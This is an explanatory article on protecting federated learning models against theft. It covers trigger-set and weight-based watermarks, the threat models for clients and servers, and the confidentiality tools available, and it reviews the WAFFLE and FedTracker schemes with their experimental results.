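# Watermarking global and local models in federated learning against model theft

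## How federated learning and model watermarks work

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with its separate holders. Phones, hospitals or companies each train the model on their own records and send the result to a coordinator, which merges the results into one shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. The researchers worked at Google and had phones in mind. Everything a person types could help train a better keyboard, but it includes passwords and private messages that are better kept out of a data centre.

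In federated learning, the training data stays where it is while the model is sent between machines. A neural network consists largely of a long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights), and anyone who receives the list can copy it. One response is a watermark, a hidden signal in the model that a secret key or secret inputs can reveal. A watermark does not prevent copying, but it helps the model's owner show where a suspicious copy came from. Preventing model theft is difficult, as Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, but the prospect of detection can deter thieves. Detection fails when a thief keeps the copy for private use, because the owner never gets to test it, and Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) explicitly exclude this case in *DAWN*.

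### One training round

In federated learning, clients train on their own data, and a server combines their results. The server holds the global model, the shared version that everyone works from.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the global model.
2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data. It goes through its examples in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the error on batch $b$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The outcome is that client's local model.
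3. The clients send their local models to the server.
4. The server averages them, weight by weight, into the next global model. This step is aggregation.

The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, gives clients with more data a larger say:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the local model of client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total number held by all participating clients.

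In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training pictures each. Ten clients trained in each round, and each took 50 small steps (five passes over its pictures, in batches of 50) before returning its local model. After 2,000 rounds, the global model correctly classified 85% of pictures it had not been trained on. By then the server had sent out the global model 20,000 times and received 20,000 local models.

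McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their weights. The averaged network performed poorly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either original network. Federated averaging relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same global model. Each local model is therefore the global model plus a change, and the average is the global model plus the average change.

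### What averaging does to one client's change

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and one weight in the global model is 0.50. One client changes it to 0.70, perhaps to plant a watermark, and the other nine leave it alone. The new global value is (0.70 + 9 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.52, so the client's change of 0.20 shrinks to 0.02. With a hundred equal clients, it would shrink to 0.002. A client that holds half of the data would keep half of its change.

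In principle, a client can move the global weight further by repeating its change. If the same client took part in every round and set the weight back to 0.70 each time, and the other clients left it unchanged, the global value would climb to 0.538, then to about 0.554, and would cover half the distance to 0.70 after seven rounds. In practice, the other clients' training also moves the weight, and the server may not pick the same client every time. If the server picks ten clients out of a hundred, each client takes part once in ten rounds on average, and the others can undo its change in the rounds between.

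Averaging preserves a change when all clients make it. If all ten move the weight up by 0.20, the average also rises by 0.20, but if one moves it up and another moves it down by the same amount, the two changes cancel. In *PPFL-RDSN* (2025), a system for federated image reconstruction, clients use a shared secret key to pick the same weights and push them in the same directions, so that averaging reinforces the mark. A client acting alone doesn't get this reinforcement. *FLClear* (2025) describes conventional watermarking schemes as unsuitable for clients in federated learning because no individual client fully controls the training.

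### White-box watermarks: a message in the weights

White-box verification tests for a watermark by reading the suspect model's parameters. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) worked out the basic method in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, and many later schemes vary it.

The owner first chooses a layer of the network and keeps the choice secret. In an image network such a layer consists of many small filters, and the owner averages them into a single vector $w$ with $M$ entries. (Someone could shuffle the filters without affecting the network's answers, provided that the next layer is rearranged to fit; averaging makes their order irrelevant.) The owner also draws a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. Multiplying a row by the weights and adding up gives a single number, the projection, and the sign of that number is the bit:

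$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Any network yields some string of bits this way. To make it yield the owner's string, Uchida and colleagues add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

$$E_R(w) = -\sum_j \big( b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j) \big), \quad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i X_{ji} w_i}}$$

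$E_0$ is the ordinary loss for the task. $E_R$ is close to zero when every projection lies well on the correct side of zero, and it grows as projections move to the wrong side. The factor $\lambda$, which they set to 0.01, controls how much $E_R$ counts relative to $E_0$. A large network has many settings of its weights that perform about equally well, so training can usually find one that also encodes the message.

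Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights and read every bit back correctly. In an unmarked network, 53% of the bits came out wrong, about what chance would give. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8.04% for the unmarked one. When they embedded the message in a finished network without training on the task at the same time, the test error had reached 10.57% by the setting at which all the bits were correct. A layer's capacity is also limited, and embedding 2,048 bits in a layer with only 1,152 averaged weights raised the error to 8.93%.

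The projection is a weighted sum, so averaging shrinks one client's effect on it by the same factor as its effect on the weights. A watermark that is readable in a local model can therefore be missing from the global model after averaging. Suppose a bit should read 1, but the projection in the global model is −0.3. One client trains it up to +0.5, so the bit reads 1 in its local model. After averaging with nine equally weighted clients that left the projection unchanged, the projection is −0.3 + 0.08 = −0.22, and the bit reads 0 again.

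### Black-box watermarks: secret questions with odd answers

A thief who offers a stolen model as an online service does not reveal its weights, so the owner needs black-box verification, which uses only queries. The owner prepares a trigger set of secret inputs with chosen, usually wrong, labels and trains the model to reproduce them. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) adapted this technique from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a hidden behaviour into a network.

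Their trigger set was 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label; one swirl of colour, for instance, was labelled "automobile". They added two of these images to every training batch. The marked CIFAR-10 networks then gave the chosen label for all 100 images, while an unmarked network did so for only 7. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. It was 93.42% without the watermark, 93.81% when they embedded it from the start, and 93.65% when they embedded it in an already trained network. *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2023) surveys other kinds of trigger image, including ordinary pictures with a word stamped on them, pictures from an unrelated task, and pictures with a particular kind of noise.

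### How many matches count as evidence

A stolen model may have forgotten some of its triggers by the time anyone tests it, so the owner needs a threshold below 100%. Take a ten-class model and 100 triggers. A model that guesses at random is right on each trigger with probability 1/10 and scores about 10 in all. Its chance of scoring at least $m$ is

$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{k=m}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{9}{10}\right)^{100-k}$$

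For 20 matches, this chance is about 1 in 500, which is weak evidence if an owner tests many models. For 30 it is about 2 in 100 million, and for 47 it is 3.6 × 10⁻²¹. *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold at 47 for this case, using a formula from Szyller and colleagues, to keep the chance of reaching it by luck below 2⁻⁶⁴ (about 5 × 10⁻²⁰). A marked model can lose 53 of its 100 triggers and still meet the threshold.

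More classes or more triggers allow a lower threshold. By the same formula, a model with 256 classes needs to match only 20% of 70 triggers. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses a 20% threshold for ten classes with 2,000 samples.

The tiny probabilities depend on how the owner built the trigger set. Szyller and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that an innocent model guesses evenly among the classes, but real networks may not. The verification method in *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the suspect model assigns random inputs to each class, and has a separate step for classes that never come up. Uneven guessing does no harm if the owner drew every label independently at random, because a random label matches any answer one time in ten. But if the labels follow a pattern, an innocent model can score highly. For example, if every trigger were labelled "automobile", an innocent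 network that classified all strange images as automobiles would score 100.

The formula also treats the 100 answers as independent. Tekgul and colleagues give the ten triggers of each class a common pattern, which makes them easy to learn. In the worst case, an unmarked model would give all ten triggers in a class the same answer, and its score would depend on ten guesses instead of a hundred. Five correct guesses would then be enough to pass the threshold, and the probability of getting at least five is about 1 in 600. *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (2017) more cautiously assumes that an unmarked model matches each of its triggers, which lie close to the border between two classes, with probability 1/2. On that assumption, an unmarked model would match at least 47 out of 100 triggers about three times in four, so 47 matches would not be evidence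 of theft. It is safer to measure how unmarked models score on the actual trigger set, as Adi and colleagues did.

The owner must also fix the trigger set before seeing the suspect model because, as Szyller and colleagues note, anyone can query a model, record its mistakes and present them as a watermark. A valid match shows only that the suspect model was derived from the marked one. In federated learning, many clients hold legitimate copies, so a watermark shared by all the copies cannot identify which client leaked the model.

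### What a watermark has to achieve

The literature uses several overlapping lists of requirements. Five of them matter most in comparing federated schemes, and federated training complicates each one.

| Requirement | What it demands | Complication in federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged accuracy (fidelity) | The marked model does its ordinary task about as well as an unmarked one | A server that embeds the watermark has no access to the clients' training data |
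| Few false accusations (integrity) | Models from other origins fail the test | Tracing a leak means telling apart clients' copies that are nearly identical |
| Capacity | The model can hold a long enough message, or enough separate messages | Several clients may each embed a message, and the messages can interfere |
| Robustness | The watermark outlasts attempts to remove it while the model stays useful | Averaging and further training wear the watermark down even without an attacker |
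| Secrecy | Nobody without the key can detect the watermark | A server that screens out unusual contributions may discard a marked local model |

Lansari and colleagues add that a method should work with any network design and need little computing power, which is a serious constraint when the clients are phones.

A scheme can do well on one requirement by giving up another. A test that gives a positive result for every model is perfectly robust, since no attack can change the result, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish marked models from unmarked ones. Lukas and colleagues make this point about watermarks that encode only their own presence. A survival rate after an attack is therefore hard to interpret without the score of unmarked models on the same test. There is a similar trade-off between capacity and accuracy, as Uchida and colleagues showed in experiments with an overfilled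 layer.

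## Who can steal a model during training, and when

An unfinished model can be worth nearly as much to a thief as the final one. Tekgul and colleagues point out that a client can save the global model one round before training ends, when it is about as accurate as it will ever be. *Black-box model watermarking in federated learning* (Sakhnovych, 2024) therefore tests separately how well watermarks protect these intermediate models.

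What a party can copy depends on its position. The table assumes ordinary federated averaging over encrypted connections, with no other protection.

| Party | A single local model | The global model during training | The final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own | In every round it takes part in | Yes, if the owner sends it to clients |
| Server | Every participant's, in every round | In every round | Yes |
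| Eavesdropper on the network | Only if the encryption fails | Only if the encryption fails | Only if the encryption fails |
| Outside buyer | No | No | Yes, if it runs on the buyer's device; an online service gives only answers |
| Peer in a serverless network | Any that other clients send to it | Any average it computes or receives | Yes |

The entries for clients, the server and buyers follow the threat models in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field. Papers commonly assume that connections are encrypted. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) makes this assumption, and *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) considers only attackers inside the system because of it. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) warns that without encryption, someone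 on the network could copy or replace models travelling in either direction.

Models can still be stolen during training when there is no central server. In BrainTorrent, a serverless design that Lansari and colleagues describe, a randomly selected client asks the others for newer versions of the model and averages what they send. Any client can therefore receive its peers' local models when it is selected.

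### Why the server can rebuild each local model

Many systems have clients send only an update, meaning the difference between their local model and the global model they started from. This does not hide the local model, because the server has the starting point:

$$w_{t+1}^{k} = w_t + \Delta_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $\Delta_{t+1}^{k}$ is the update from client $k$. Some clients instead send the gradient $g$ from a single training step. The server then computes $w_t - \eta g$. It knows the step size $\eta$ because it normally sets this value.

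A server that has both the global model and a client's local model can also learn about the client's data. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, demonstrated this with the next-word prediction model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. They trained it for one step on a six-word sentence and compared the final layer before and after. The entries for those six words had moved in the opposite direction from all the others. In further tests, they recovered typed words with high accuracy and could often reconstruct whole sentences. Theft of a local model can therefore expose the client's data as well as give away its work.

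### How a client gets at a hidden model

A hospital or bank that trains on its own machines can copy the model file. On a phone, the application may encrypt the model or keep it out of the user's reach, but the phone has to decrypt the model to train or run it. Someone with full control of the device can read it at that point. Tekgul and colleagues name two ways to get the model, reverse engineering the application and watching the program while it runs.

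Studies of phone apps give an idea of how well hiding a model on a device works. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, review one that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Techniques that read models from memory or through side channels (indirect traces such as timing) worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. Another team's tool, DeMistify, finds a model in an app and generates scripts to run it outside its intended use. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps, despite protections such as encryption and scrambled code. These were finished models, but federated learning also puts models on devices that someone else controls.

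### Free riders

Some clients join only to collect the model. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) defines a free rider as a client that fakes its update and pretends to have trained on local data. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model to evaluate loans. One bank with no data uploads invented updates and receives a good model built with the other banks' data and computing power. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that other free riders have suitable data but withhold it.

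The simplest way to free-ride is to return the global model unchanged. If one of ten equal clients does this, the global model moves nine tenths as far in that round as it would have with the nine honest clients alone. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved under simplifying assumptions that training still converges, on average, to the honest clients' model. The free rider therefore loses very little by not contributing. It loses even less if it claims a small dataset, because a smaller claimed share disturbs the result less.

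A server can easily recognise its own model when a client sends it back, so free riders disguise it. They can add random noise to it. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes another method, in which they subtract two consecutive global models and submit the difference as their own training. Servers can respond by scoring contributions and giving poor contributors less in return. However, a client receives the global model at the start of a round, before it has returned anything to score. Excluding the client stops it from getting later versions, but it keeps the copy it already has.

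### What confidentiality tools hide

Four kinds of tool limit what the parties can see. Their main purpose is to protect the clients' data, so they protect the model unevenly.

| Tool | What it hides, and from whom | Thefts that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Local models from the server, and also the global model if only clients can decrypt it | Clients copy each decrypted global model |
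| Secure aggregation | Individual local models from the server | The server and the clients copy the global model |
| Trusted hardware at the server | Local models from the server's operator, and also the global model if the hardware does not release it | Clients copy whatever the system sends them |
| Trusted hardware at the clients | The model from the client that trains or runs it | The server copies any model it receives; a client can imitate a model it can query |
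| Differential privacy | Each person's influence on the model, from anyone who sees it | All the thefts in the first table |

**Homomorphic encryption** lets the server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one secret key, so a single client can expose everyone's local model by passing the key to the server. Threshold encryption splits the key among the clients, so they can decrypt the average only by working together. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini (2025) report in *FuSeFL* that homomorphic encryption often slows training by several orders of magnitude. It also favours simple sums, which makes it harder for the server to use robust aggregation (rules that discard or limit unusual contributions).

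Splitting the key creates its own weakness. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026; first presented in 2024) explains that the usual security proofs assume the attacker never sees decrypted data, but in federated learning the clients see a decrypted average every round. If decryption sometimes gives wrong results, an attacker can use them to work out the secret key, as earlier researchers did against several widely used encryption libraries. An attacker who had also kept the encrypted local models could then decrypt them all.

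Clients can hide the traces of the key by adding a large amount of random "smudging" noise during decryption, but this makes the encrypted messages larger. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues compared two standard schemes, BFV and CKKS, and found that CKKS remained competitive even with heavy noise. Threshold encryption therefore remains an option despite their criticism, but it needs careful configuration. Even when it works perfectly, every client receives the decrypted global model.

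The security of BFV and CKKS depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem known as Ring-LWE. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of this problem. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that the attack is far out of practical reach against current US standards but is expected to improve. For federated learning, the worry would be a thief who records encrypted local models now and decrypts them much later.

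**Secure aggregation** gives the server only the sum of the clients' contributions. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its weight and the other subtracts. Suppose the weights are 0.70 and 0.50 and the random number is 3.10. The first client sends 3.80 and the second sends −2.60. The server can't work out either weight from these numbers, but they add up to 1.20, the sum of the weights. If the server controls all the other clients in a sum, it can subtract their contributions and recover the remaining one. Suliman and Leith note that the company running the server usually also runs the system that vouches for clients' identities, so clients have to trust it not to invent participants. Secure aggregation also requires extra communication and prevents the server from checking whether a client has returned the global model unchanged.

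**Trusted hardware**, or a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot normally read. It can also prove to others which program it is running. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described such environments as short of memory and unable to use graphics processors. The hardware has since improved, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from protected graphics processors at under 7% for running a language model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for cloud servers, and phones have fewer resources. Side channels remain a problem on both servers and phones.

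**Differential privacy** adds calibrated noise during training so that no one person's data has much effect on the outcome. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's records, and any set $S$ of possible models, the training procedure $A$ must satisfy

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a very small $\delta$, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ and usually a less accurate model. A stolen copy then reveals less about individuals but works as well for the thief as for the owner.

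### Where deployed systems place their trust

In 2022, Suliman and Leith found that Gboard did not yet use secure aggregation, so users had to trust Google's server with their individual updates. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a later system that combined secure aggregation with differential privacy, though phones still received the model and trained it.

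*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted hardware on Google's servers for training. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process the data. Clients no longer train local models or receive a new global model each round, so they cannot steal either. The system instead depends on trusting AMD and Intel, which make the processors, and outsiders who inspect the published code. If the hardware's protections fail, an attacker gets raw training data rather than only model updates, a risk that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had advised against taking.

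Meta's Papaya system trains on phones and combines the updates inside trusted hardware on the server. This protects the updates from the operator but leaves the model on the phones. Intel's OpenFL can also use trusted hardware on the clients, partly to protect the model as intellectual property. Daly and colleagues also mention Apple's systems for speech recognition and typing, and projects in which hospitals or banks train models together.

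None of the works cited above reports a malicious theft from a federated project. Their arguments rest on what an attacker could do, or on invented cases such as the bank that joins without data. In the closest documented event, Suliman and Leith extracted Gboard's working next-word model from the app for research and used its weights in their experiments. This proves that a client can take a production model. It is hard to know how often anyone does so for gain, because a thief who uses a copy privately leaves nothing to discover, and an affected company may prefer to keep quiet.

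### The case for keeping the model secret instead

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini argue that watermarking acts too late, since it only helps to detect thefts that have already happened. This argument is strongest when the model itself is sensitive, because attackers can sometimes use a model to reconstruct training data or find out whether a particular person's record was in it. If a hospital's model leaks, proving ownership doesn't protect the patients' privacy. Keeping local and intermediate models confidential can also protect them without requiring a watermark to survive hundreds of rounds of averaging.

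FuSeFL aims to let clients train a model that none of them can see. It splits every weight into two random-looking shares. With arithmetic that wraps around at 100, for example, a weight stored as 50 could become 73 and 77, which add up to 150 and wrap to 50. Either share alone could come from any possible weight. Two clients hold one share each and train jointly through a cryptographic protocol. Two servers then average the shares without combining the two shares of any weight.

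With 16,000 clients, FuSeFL trained up to about 13 times faster than an earlier system with similar aims. One variant reached 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits with a small network, the same as secure training without federation. These results show that the idea works on a small scale, but Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini compared FuSeFL only with other cryptographic systems, ran all the parties on one computer, and tested no task harder than digit recognition.

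FuSeFL also makes demanding security assumptions for a defence against theft. It needs one trusted server, and clients that may be curious but still follow the rules. Two partners who pooled their shares would have the whole model, so the trusted server keeps partners anonymous and changes the pairs each round. However, one company might control many clients. If it ran 100 out of 1,000 clients and the pairing were random, it would hold both shares in about five of the 500 pairs each round.

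The usual objection to proposals of this kind is their overhead. Tekgul and colleagues reject homomorphic encryption of the model during local training partly because it would cause delays, add data traffic and burden honest clients. Google's new system weakens this objection, at least for small models. Daly and colleagues trained an English keyboard model in three weeks, compared with two months for its predecessor, and users typed about as well with it. They have so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters and expect much larger ones to need protected graphics processors and faster links between machines.

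A harder problem is that many clients need a model they can use. By early 2024, Google had put more than 30 Gboard language models on phones in over 15 countries, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). A keyboard has to respond immediately, and hospitals that train a model together generally expect to use it afterwards. Even a system that hides the model during training has to give these clients a working one at the end.

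Trusted hardware on the client's device offers partial protection. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe TBNet, which splits a finished model in two. The part in ordinary memory is of little use by itself, and only the final answer leaves the protected part. A client can then use the model without reading all of its weights, but it can still collect answers and train an imitation on them. An owner who sells access only through an online service faces the same risk from customers. An owner can also combine confidentiality with watermarking, two approaches that Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini call "orthogonal". It could hide the model during training and rely on a watermark for copies that later leave its control.

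## The case for the model owner marking the global model

An owner who relies on a watermark must decide who embeds it. In a project like Gboard, one company designs the model, runs the server and keeps the result, while the clients are phones whose users want a better keyboard. The simplest arrangement in that case is for the server to mark the global model. Tekgul and colleagues developed the first such scheme for federated learning, called WAFFLE.

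### A trusted server and self-interested clients

WAFFLE assumes a single model owner, who supplies the untrained model and receives the finished one. The owner trusts the server and shares the secret trigger set only with the server. Any client may be a thief, who can save every model it receives and alter the copies later.

Tekgul and colleagues expect even clients who plan to steal the global model to follow the rules during training, because sabotaging the model would make their own copies less accurate. They also assume that each client holds little data, since a client with plenty could train its own model instead of stealing one.

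The incentive argument is stronger against sabotage than against rival watermarks. Adi and colleagues planted a trigger set with hardly any effect on accuracy, so a client could add its own trigger set without ruining the model it hopes to steal. To counter this, Tekgul and colleagues propose that the owner register the trigger set in a time-stamped public record before training begins.

They considered letting a few trusted clients embed the watermark, but the server would then have to treat those clients differently during training and aggregation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, point out that a malicious client could discard the triggers it was given. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, worry that a client with permission to plant a watermark could also plant a harmful backdoor, since the server can hardly monitor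 what clients embed.

### Why marking the model once is not enough

The owner could embed the watermark before training starts. Every client would then begin from a marked model, so averaging would not dilute the mark as it dilutes a change made by one client. The mark still fades, because the clients' data contains no triggers. Nothing in their training reinforces the secret answers, and their updates gradually overwrite the weights that produce those answers. A client with 500 pictures, batches of 50 and five passes per round takes 10,000 small training steps over 200 rounds without seeing a single trigger.

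If the server watermarks only the finished model, later training rounds can't weaken the watermark, but every copy sent to clients before then is unmarked. Suppose the server picks ten of 100 clients at random in each round. About 65 of the 100 will take part at least once in the last ten rounds and receive a nearly finished model with no watermark.

Copies taken much earlier in training are also useful. In training runs without a watermark, Sakhnovych measured 82.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds and 87.06% after fifty. A model for recognising handwritten digits reached 95.5% after five rounds and 99.03% at the end. An owner who wants to protect every useful copy therefore needs a watermark that is present almost from the start and remains throughout training.

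### Marking after every aggregation

WAFFLE combines early marking with regular repairs:

1. The owner creates 100 trigger images with chosen labels and gives them to the server.
2. Before the first round, the server trains the untrained model on the triggers alone until it gives the chosen label for all of them.
3. The server sends the marked model to the selected clients, who train it on their own data as usual.
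4. The server averages the local models and tests the average on the triggers.
5. If the average gets fewer than 98% of the triggers right, the server trains it on the triggers again. It stops at 98% or after 100 passes through the trigger set, whichever comes first.
6. The server sends out the result, and the process repeats from step 3.

The retraining works like ordinary training, except that each batch contains only triggers. In their experiments, Tekgul and colleagues set the server's step size to a twentieth of the clients' to disturb the model as little as possible. The initial training on triggers in step 2 shortens the later retraining.

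Because the server changes the model after averaging, every selected client receives the change undiluted. With the client described above, the watermark has to last through 50 steps of local training before the next repair, instead of 10,000. The server can also use any aggregation rule, including one that throws out unusual contributions, because the watermark is not part of a client's contribution. The clients do nothing differently and need not know the watermark exists.

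The server has no images from the clients, so it has to make its own triggers. WAFFLE starts with images of random noise and adds a different pattern for each class, each with its own colour, shape, orientation and position. The owner needs to know only the size of the input images and the number of classes. Because all the triggers of a class share an easily learned pattern, the server should need less retraining.

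### Results on digits and small pictures

Tekgul and colleagues tested WAFFLE on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They divided the training images evenly and at random among 100 clients, and the server selected ten clients per round. They trained a small five-layer network on MNIST and a much larger one, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. They varied how much each client trained per round and compared WAFFLE with marking the model only before training.

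The table gives the percentage of trigger images to which the final global model still assigned the owner's chosen labels, averaged over four kinds of trigger.

| Task and method | 1 local pass per round, 250 rounds | 5 local passes, 200 rounds | 10 local passes, 150 rounds | 20 local passes, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, marked only before training | 24% | 30% | 22.75% | 31% |
| MNIST, WAFFLE | 99% | 99% | 98.5% | 98.75% |
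| CIFAR-10, marked only before training | 15% | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, WAFFLE | 99% | 99.5% | 99% | 99.75% |

WAFFLE easily exceeded the 47% threshold, while watermarks embedded only before training never reached it. On CIFAR-10 the early watermark had almost disappeared, since an unmarked model guessing evenly among ten classes would get at least 15 of 100 triggers right about 7% of the time. Such a model would almost never reach the scores of 30% and 31% on MNIST, so some of the watermark survived there, though too little to meet the researchers' strict standard.

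The marked models were almost as accurate as unmarked ones. With the patterned noise images, accuracy fell by at most 0.17 percentage points on MNIST and 0.63 on CIFAR-10. Images of pure noise lowered accuracy more on MNIST, by about 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Tekgul and colleagues also found that, with the patterned images, the server's retraining passes equalled 3.06% of the clients' local passes on MNIST and 2.97% on CIFAR-10. The extra work is even smaller when measured by images processed, because a retraining pass covers 100 triggers while a local pass covers 500 or 600 images. WAFFLE sends no additional data over the network, and with the patterned images the models needed no more rounds to become accurate. But the clients have to wait while the server retrains. Xu and colleagues found that WAFFLE's marking took 6.15 seconds on CIFAR-10.

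In practice, clients rarely hold random, equal shares of the data, so Tekgul and colleagues ran a second test in which each client had pictures from only two of the ten classes. The final models still classified 99% or 100% of the triggers correctly, and their accuracy stayed within about 0.8 percentage points of the unmarked models. On CIFAR-10, marking increased computation by 2.04% to 4.17%.

### Do the results hold up?

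Another research group, Xu and colleagues, later tested WAFFLE with ten clients on four image datasets, each distributed both evenly and unevenly across the clients. The marked models averaged 65.31% accuracy, compared with 65.44% for unmarked ones, and the largest loss across the eight settings was 0.39 percentage points. One of the networks was a vision transformer, a newer design than those in the original experiments.

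Sakhnovych looked more closely at the models clients receive during training. On CIFAR-10, every global model the server sent out met the target of 98% accuracy on the triggers. The final models classified 98% to 100% of the triggers correctly, except in one failed run. When the data was evenly spread, fewer than a tenth of the passes over the triggers came in the last 30 of 50 rounds, because later training did little damage to the watermark.

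With pure-noise triggers on MNIST, the server sometimes reached its limit of 100 passes before the network had learned the triggers, and sent the model out anyway. In two of three runs with evenly spread data, this produced two or three global models that a thief could have used directly, because they were within five points of full accuracy but scored below 47% on the triggers. In the third run, the model learned neither the digits nor the triggers. Sakhnovych suggests that the small network, with about 490,000 parameters, had too little room to memorise 100 unrelated images, whereas VGG-16 has 138 million parameters. With patterned noise, no such unprotected models appeared.

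Studies differ on how much retraining the patterns save. In Tekgul and colleagues' original experiments, pure noise needed the least retraining of all the trigger types. Sakhnovych found that it needed nearly four times as many passes as patterned noise on CIFAR-10, and about 25 times as many on MNIST. Part of the difference may be because Tekgul and colleagues lowered the step size for pure noise on MNIST to stop the training from breaking down, and Sakhnovych did not. Both studies favour the patterned images, since pure noise reduced accuracy in one and made training unreliable in the other.

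One remedy for the gaps is to raise the target for the triggers as the model gets better at its real task. Sakhnovych tested this and found fewer poorly marked models among those worth stealing, but the server had to do more computing. A server could also withhold any model that fails the ownership test and keep training it until it passes.

### When retraining ruins the model

The results look much worse for networks with batch normalisation, which repeatedly rescale their internal signals to an average of zero and a standard spread, using statistics from the data that passes through them. Shao and colleagues applied WAFFLE to two such image networks on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Accuracy fell from 86.79% to 27.91% for AlexNet and from 89.92% to 21.34% for VGG-16. The results were about as bad with up to 50 clients.

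Tekgul and colleagues had deliberately chosen a version of VGG-16 without these layers, and it lost less than one point. The layers therefore explain more of the collapse than the network's size or general design. The noise images used as triggers have very different statistics from real pictures, so when the server trains on them alone, the layers' rescaling adapts to them and no longer suits the clients' data.

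In a milder form of the problem, any network that learns a new task tends to lose an old one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix examples of both tasks in each training batch, as Adi and colleagues did with their triggers. Lansari and colleagues note that the server cannot do this because it has no data for the main task. They add that triggers so unlike ordinary inputs are easier for a thief to spot.

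Shao and colleagues propose two changes in their own scheme, FedTracker. The server freezes the batch normalisation layers while it trains on the triggers. It also keeps a running sum $m$ of the gradients from the clients' training, as a substitute for the data it lacks. Before each retraining step, it compares the trigger gradient $g$ with $m$ by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, written $\langle g, m \rangle$. A negative result means that learning the triggers would push the model against what the clients have taught it. The server then removes the conflicting part:

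$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{\langle g, m \rangle}{\lVert m \rVert^2}\, m$$

For example, a model with two weights might have the gradients $m = (1, 0)$ and $g = (-0.3, 0.4)$. The sum of products is −0.3, so the gradients conflict over the first weight. The corrected gradient is $(0, 0.4)$, so the server teaches the model the triggers by changing only the second weight.

Freezing the layers addresses the cause of the collapse, but the case for the gradient correction is weaker. Sakhnovych tested the correction on networks without batch normalisation. It made no notable difference on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it mostly increased the amount of retraining, because it holds back each step, and all three runs with pure-noise triggers and uneven data failed.

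The server can also limit the damage by keeping an unmarked model. In Merkle-Sign, a scheme that Sakhnovych describes, the server marks a copy of the model before each round and sends that copy to the clients. It then applies the clients' combined changes to the unmarked original, so the direct effects of training on triggers don't build up from round to round.

### Language models and image generators

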